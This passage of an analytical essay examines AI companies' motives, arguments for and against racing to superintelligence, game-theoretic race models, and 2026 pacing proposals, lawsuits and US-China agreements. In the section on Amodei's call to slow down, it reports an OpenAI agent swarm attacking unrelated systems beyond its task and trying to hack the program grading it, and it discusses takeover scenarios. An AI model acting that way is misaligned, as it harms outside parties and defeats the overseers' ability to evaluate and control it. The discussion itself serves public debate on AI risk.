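Other critics make the reverse accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the danger because fear benefits their business. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that some of those who warn are "self-interested opportunists", chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from new competitors. Fisher and Severini quote him in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) as an example of how quickly this debate turns to motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture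 strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Critics repeated the charge in June 2026, when Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without much human help. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares at the time. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted all AI laboratories, including itself, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown. Futurism called that convenient, because Anthropic had just become the most valuable AI company and a halt would preserve its lead. Gary Marcus called the warning a "bait and switch".

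Such warnings could plausibly help a company convince investors that its product is extremely powerful and attract the safety-minded researchers it wants to hire. But it is not clear that a halt would help the leading company. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so it would give up more progress by stopping than a slower company would. If the agreement stopped only the most advanced work, competitors could also use the time to catch up. The timing of the warnings is weak evidence of self-interest, because a company that sincerely feared self-improvement would also speak up when self-improvement seemed near.

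In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), the technology journalist who reported Sacks's attack, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Albergotti bases this on long experience of judging companies' claims, which is some evidence, but readers can't check it. Even an honest warning can serve the company that gives it. The same article mentions a sharper criticism from the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but says this makes matters worse, because when people known for their caution build AI, they make it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

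Warnings from staff are a better test, because individuals may lose by giving them. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He said that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport) quotes Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026).

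Hubinger kept his job. As the threshold above shows, someone can believe in a 10% risk and still work on the project, and he may also think his work lowers the risk. His estimate makes it hard to argue that everyone at Anthropic is complacent, but it also means that the company's head of alignment science accepts a risk that most societies would not allow in any other industry.

Sacks argued that the resignation was an organised campaign. In *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that takes his side, amuseonx lays out the evidence. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and professional AI safety advocates spread his message within minutes. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy programmer who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, had recommended grants to some organisations in the same network. amuseonx concedes that no document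 shows Tallinn directing anyone.

Most of this concerns publicity. Coxon evidently told a newspaper in advance, as people with important announcements often do, and that has no bearing on whether he was right. Tallinn's position is also ambiguous, because as an early investor in Anthropic he stands to lose if governments stop it from building. But the newsletter does report one important fact, which is that Coxon answered "No, not yet" when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners. His warning was a forecast of what competition would do, made by somebody who had seen the work up close, and he had revealed no hidden accident or suppressed result.

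He is not an isolated case. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. The list preserved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, identifies 533 of them as employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI and 191 of Google. If a slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead, its own staff may have had little to lose by signing, but that doesn't explain why employees of its competitors signed. But signing alongside a thousand colleagues is a far smaller sacrifice than resigning, and 267 of the signatories withheld their names.

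The campaigners outside the companies face the same suspicion. Dossier's opinion article *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* responds to the MisAnthropic Statement by arguing that its signatories want power too. It mentions proposals from their organisations to put all AI chips in declared facilities and to restrict some research. Those proposals would give governments a great deal of power, so they should be examined carefully, but they do not show that the signatories are wrong about Anthropic. Some signatories, such as Thomas Wolf, also have commercial interests in the matter. Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes models that compete with Claude.

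### When a motive matters

Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, claims on both sides would be refuted, even those that contradict each other. Rejecting a claim because of the speaker's motives is a mistake that logicians call the circumstantial ad hominem. The same applies to temperament. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributed his fear of AI partly to being "mildly depressed". That may explain why he worries, but it doesn't refute his arguments.

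A motive does matter when people have to take somebody's word. Suppose a design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an independent reviewer approves 90% of safe designs and 20% of unsafe ones. The reviewer's approval raises the chance that the design is safe from 50% to 82%. A reviewer who owns shares in the company might instead approve 99% of safe designs and 80% of unsafe ones. This reviewer's approval raises the chance only to 55%, so it is almost worthless as evidence of safety, though it still isn't evidence of danger.

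If the shareholder refuses, however, the probability that the design is unsafe is 95%, compared with 89% if the independent reviewer refuses. A warning from someone who stands to lose by it therefore deserves extra weight. That extra weight disappears if the person gains from warning, because they would then warn whether or not the design was safe. By this standard, Coxon's warning deserves more weight than a company's announcement before a share sale. It is good evidence of what he believes but weaker evidence of the risk, because he was forecasting something that nobody has observed.

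Motive doesn't matter when anyone can check the reasoning. The derivation of the unilateralist's curse would be just as valid if a rival company had paid for it. Anyone can read the changes to Anthropic's safety policy, whoever points them out. But the public has to take Anthropic's word that the evidence it removed from METR's report was too sensitive to publish, so Anthropic's commercial interest is relevant there. METR saw that evidence and could contradict the company, which makes the company's word easier to accept.

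Motives can also help explain a mistake once someone has shown that there is one. Many of the accusations in this dispute start with why an opponent would want to believe something and never address whether it is true.

Who should have authority is a separate question. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case, even if nobody can find a fault in the judge's reasoning, because other people cannot easily tell when an interest has affected a judgment. The same rule would prevent any AI company from having the final say on whether its own model is safe to launch. Amodei has taken a step toward this by supporting independent evaluators who work inside the laboratories. But if an evaluator can only publish a report, the decision stays with the company, and so with the people who gain most from a launch.

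## Whether refraining would make matters worse

Builders can answer almost any objection by saying that if they stop, somebody less careful will build superintelligence instead. A person can believe that superintelligence is dangerous and that no builder deserves trust, and still go ahead for this reason.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for stopping in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", his April 2000 essay in Wired. He warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three could produce things that copy themselves. These technologies required mainly knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large government laboratories, and companies were developing them for profit. Joy thought any shield against them would be about as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He saw relinquishment,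 including giving up certain kinds of knowledge, as the only realistic course.

Joy called an arms race perhaps the greatest danger, since it is very hard to end once it has begun. He took as his model the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so creating them would have added to the threats against the United States. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The same reasoning counts against the builders' reply, because a careful group that builds first may also show a careless group how to do it.

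The precedent is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. But the United States does not seem to have been less safe for giving up its own. Joy accepted that checking compliance would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the website Extropy.org, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and complained of his "public show of ignorance".

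### The risk comparison of 2001

In April 2001 Eugen Leitl told the Extropians list that Joy was "right on the money". He wrote that a non-negligible chance of catastrophe was enough for him to oppose the experiment. He didn't much like Joy's term, and asked people to "just hold the horses until we're ready".

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can eliminate every risk to humanity's survival, and that people who can't tolerate any such risk will choose badly. He compared two options. The first carries a 20% risk. The second has a 1% chance of eliminating the risk and a 99% chance of failing, in which case rogue groups build AI or nanotechnology in secret and the risk is 60%. The second option's total risk is 0.99 × 60%, or 59.4%, about three times that of the first. He thought Joy preferred the second option only because Joy treated a 20% risk and a 60% risk as equally disastrous.

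The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the 1%, for which Yudkowsky gave no evidence. If restraint has a probability s of working, then with his other figures it leaves a risk of (1 − s) × 60%. Restraint is therefore the better choice when s is above two thirds, because the risk is then below 20%.

Let G be the risk of going ahead, F the risk if people try restraint and fail, and H the risk that remains if restraint holds. Restraint is better when s is greater than (F − G)/(F − H). The first row below uses Yudkowsky's figures, and each other row changes one of them.

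| Risk of going ahead | Risk if restraint fails | Risk left if restraint holds | Restraint is better if it succeeds more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The second row is closest to Leitl's request, because he wanted a delay and whoever built the machine afterwards would still run some risk. In the third row a failed attempt at restraint does less harm, and in the fourth the builders are less competent than they think.

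In late 2002, Yudkowsky admitted that he could not build a superintelligence safely, which gave him reason to move towards the fourth row. He now expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. A failed attempt at restraint can't be worse than that, so restraint is worth trying even if it has almost no chance of success. The comparison he used against Joy now supports the international halt he campaigns for.

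He was also unfair to Joy, who had worried about a race and proposed inspections to prevent one. But he reasonably asked Leitl for an explanation of why slowing down would reduce the risk, as detailed as his own argument that slowing down would increase it.

### Uploads before AI

In June 2002, Leitl wanted to slow the most dangerous experiments and develop technology that made human beings less vulnerable. AI as clever as an insect or a small mammal seemed safe to him, and he would discourage only groups aiming for human-level AI. When another subscriber, Lee Corbin, said that "someone somewhere will do this", Leitl replied that this assumed that the outcome was certain and that nobody could intervene. He doubted that a project could grow large enough to succeed and stay secret.

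Corbin worried that the first group to succeed might be the one that saved time by leaving out everything that would make its machine kind, so he wanted to encourage the groups trying to put kindness in. Michael Roy Ames thought that nobody could stop the experiments, because millions of computers around the world could run them. Ames (2002) wrote that if the good guys flinched from using AI, the bad guys would surely take it up, and that relinquishment was suicide.

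The day after Leitl's message, Yudkowsky demanded a concrete alternative. Leitl had once described one in an online chat. A small group of people would upload themselves and refrain from increasing their intelligence while they scanned a few million others, suspended the copies and distributed them around the solar system. Only then would they lift this restriction, and they would have to do it all before anyone built a seed AI. When Yudkowsky raised this plan on the mailing list, Leitl said it was just a sample and that nobody should take it seriously.

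Yudkowsky thought it was impossible to upload millions of people before anyone built an AI. A world with enough computing power for the uploads would also have plenty in basements, and somebody would use it to build one. He asked whether Leitl imagined a world government that controlled every computer, and said that even this would not work. Leitl replied that people would advance the alternatives while preventing a seed AI. He regarded enforcing a ban as a separate matter to settle later, but Yudkowsky called it "the crux of the entire issue".

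Yudkowsky also argued that a slowdown would hold back universities and non-profits before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states, and that the first superintelligence would then come from whoever cared least about the danger.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about uploads. Nobody has uploaded a person, and AI has advanced enormously anyway. He was also right that a ban means little until somebody explains how to enforce it. Leitl was right that enforcement was possible in principle, because a government can find the huge data centres that today's most capable systems need. The millions of ordinary computers that Ames pointed to have not produced a rival, although that could change if researchers learn to train such systems on much less hardware.

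Voluntary restraint does slow careful people first, because only people who care about the danger volunteer. This is a much weaker objection to a limit that inspectors enforce on everyone. Leitl's advice on the decision itself looks better in hindsight, because the war that was expected to make delay deadly did not happen.

### How the argument founded companies

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects explanations from the founders of today's AI companies, who inherited this dispute. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant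 than a spectator.

According to the same work, the race probably explains less of this behaviour than optimism, a culture that has grown used to extreme risk, and people repeating the arguments without really feeling them. Bridge engineers aim for less than one chance in 100,000 of a serious structural failure in fifty years, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. The work also claims that engineers who now say China would build superintelligence first did not say so when OpenAI began. That may reveal something about their motives, but the argument could still be a good one even if they adopted it late.

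Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the most developed version of the builders' reply. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, much as Ames had in 2002. Amodei founded Anthropic in the belief that a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies become much more interested in those practices after a few people have done this. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also makes the field move faster.

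Suppose two companies will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, each with a 60% risk of disaster, and a third company would run a 20% risk. If the third company stays out of the race, the risk is 60%. If it joins and all three are equally likely to finish first, the risk falls to 47%, the average of 20%, 60% and 60%. But if the extra competition makes the other two careless enough to run an 80% risk, the average is 60% again, and joining doesn't reduce the risk.

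This differs from Yudkowsky's comparison, in which going ahead meant a 20% risk for everyone. He expected the first seed AI to end the race, but Anthropic's competitors have carried on after its releases.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect caution. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that its AI works equals its safety level, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds if another team succeeds. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

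Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, by an amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance when s = μ/(e × n), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if that comes out negative. With μ equal to 1, the risks are:

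| Number of teams | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In the model, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67% if nothing else changes. It would have to bring the enmity among all three teams below two thirds to justify joining. Amodei's story about recruits suggests that companies copy one another's safety practices, which would help, but it doesn't show that they mind losing any less. The model also leaves out his main hope, that one team could discover a safety method that everyone else then uses.

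In this model, more information increases the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own skill, or if both learn everything. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. But the teams in the model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond to each other. Real companies watch their rivals for years, and that can reverse the result.

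### When rivals would stop

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out that case and rejects it, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and isn't in a country's own interest. The game changes if the disaster would also ruin the winner, because each side may then want to stop as long as the other does. The difficulty is that each has to trust the other to stop.

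At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask what an agreement would require. In their model, two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each step raises a firm's profits and the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3%. If that month carries a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues even when its rival has stopped, but at 5% it stops as long as its rival does. When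 each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the percentage gain in profits from further development equals the added chance of disaster.

If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly, that firm may wait a long time for its rival to follow, so both may race until the disaster comes. They may also do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster news does not always help, because it also gives a firm a reason to wait for its rival to stop first.

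*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), their second paper, models firms that can slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of the safety research. Both firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves without government intervention if it is high. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and reacts.

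These papers show that self-interest can produce restraint, which Yudkowsky's argument about the careful ignored. The amount of restraint is less reassuring, because the firms in these papers count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. In the example above, they accept a 1% chance of disaster every month for 3% more money. They also know how large the danger is, whereas real builders disagree about it, so the unilateralist's curse still applies in practice.

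People don't always calculate like this either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers traced unsafe choices partly to early habits, the opponent's behaviour, the fear of falling behind and a taste for risk. But each player's risk affected only that player, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back when a disaster would strike both.

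### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

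In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. He thought studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period was like studying human psychology on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Leitl's request to wait until people are ready, except that Amodei explained what they would do in the meantime.

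He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He did not propose to stop training models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate, which gives China a reason to doubt the offer.

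His rivals agreed the same day. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Hassabis also supported Amodei. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes, however, that the replies from Altman and Musk fell short of endorsing the whole plan. It is easy to agree that everyone should slow down, but the replies do show that none of the four would defend racing as desirable in itself.

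A second warning came on 28 September from a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft, and a co-founder of Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they thought a year's worth of advances might one day take weeks. They said this was far from certain, since limited computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. They asked governments to watch how far companies had automated their research, and to prepare ways of pausing it. Preparing for a pause would burden companies much less than slowing down, and people who disagree about the danger can both support it. Governments must prepare in advance because, the group wrote, people may have no time left to act "once an intelligence explosion begins".

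### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the public statements of 12 September were an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption.

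Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs object to companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Yet staff from several laboratories had already said in July that competition puts them under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". If the plaintiffs are right about the law, it forbids the joint restraint that might last, and a company can slow down only by itself and at a competitive disadvantage.

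The suit doesn't make a coordinated slowdown impossible. Matching public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and these set no timetable or limit. A government could also avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. Antitrust law still serves a purpose here, because companies that can agree to delay a dangerous model could also agree to delay one that is merely expensive, and customers would struggle to tell the difference. That is a good reason to make the terms of any agreement public.

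### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement. He still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As a first step, the company promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

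Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to someone who suggests slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He now thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. For the sake of argument, he assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off.

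On that assumption, the 14-day wait that Amodei's company has promised would add up to 84 days over six waits. The wait of 60 to 90 days in the law he proposes would add up to between 12 and 18 months, so the law might provide roughly the extra year or two that he said would greatly reduce the risk. Both totals overstate the time gained, because staff can go on using the previous model while they wait.

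The gap between 14 days and 60 is a fair measure of how much competition affects a company that says it wants to slow down. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic could have shown more restraint. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect this much restraint to cost them money.

### What governments have agreed

The American government has so far sought to make development safer, but not slower. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed a White House accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and it leaves the pace of development to the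 companies. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said at the same event that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

Trump had been just as plain a few days earlier, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because China was at least a year behind.

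That lead supports slowing down as much as it supports refusing to. If a country is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its former speed while its rival keeps up the old pace, the rival catches up after L/(1 − f) months. With a 12-month lead, the United States could go at half speed for two years before China caught up, but with a three-month lead it could do so for only six months. Trump's own estimate therefore allows for roughly the delay that Amodei wants, even if China promises nothing. A rival that copies the leader's models could catch up sooner, however.

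The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day of a more specific understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wants to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out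 that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work.

These agreements cover what armies may do with AI and whom to call after an accident, but they do not limit how fast anyone develops it. They still have some value, because governments that have never exchanged a report about an AI accident are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into a data centre.

### Whether restraint can be coordinated

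In 2001 the "someone else" in Yudkowsky's argument was a rogue group that nobody could name. In 2026 it is largely the four companies whose leaders said they wanted to slow down. Each can truthfully say that its rivals would carry on without it, and restraint by one company alone is unlikely to succeed. But restraint is much more likely to succeed if a common rule binds them all, so the argument that excuses a single company does not excuse the industry as a whole.

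Evaluators inside the companies could see a hidden lead before it reached the public, and the models of racing firms require that kind of visibility. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to. But an evaluator can only check compliance with a limit, and nobody has set one. The White House has refused to, and if the companies set a limit without it, they face a lawsuit and competition from rivals who don't join.

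China remains the best reason for doubt. Xi's words about human control could reflect a sincere wish for restraint, the wish of any country that is behind to see the leader slow down, or both. The United States could learn more by proposing a limit that inspectors would check in both countries, but neither summit produced such a proposal.
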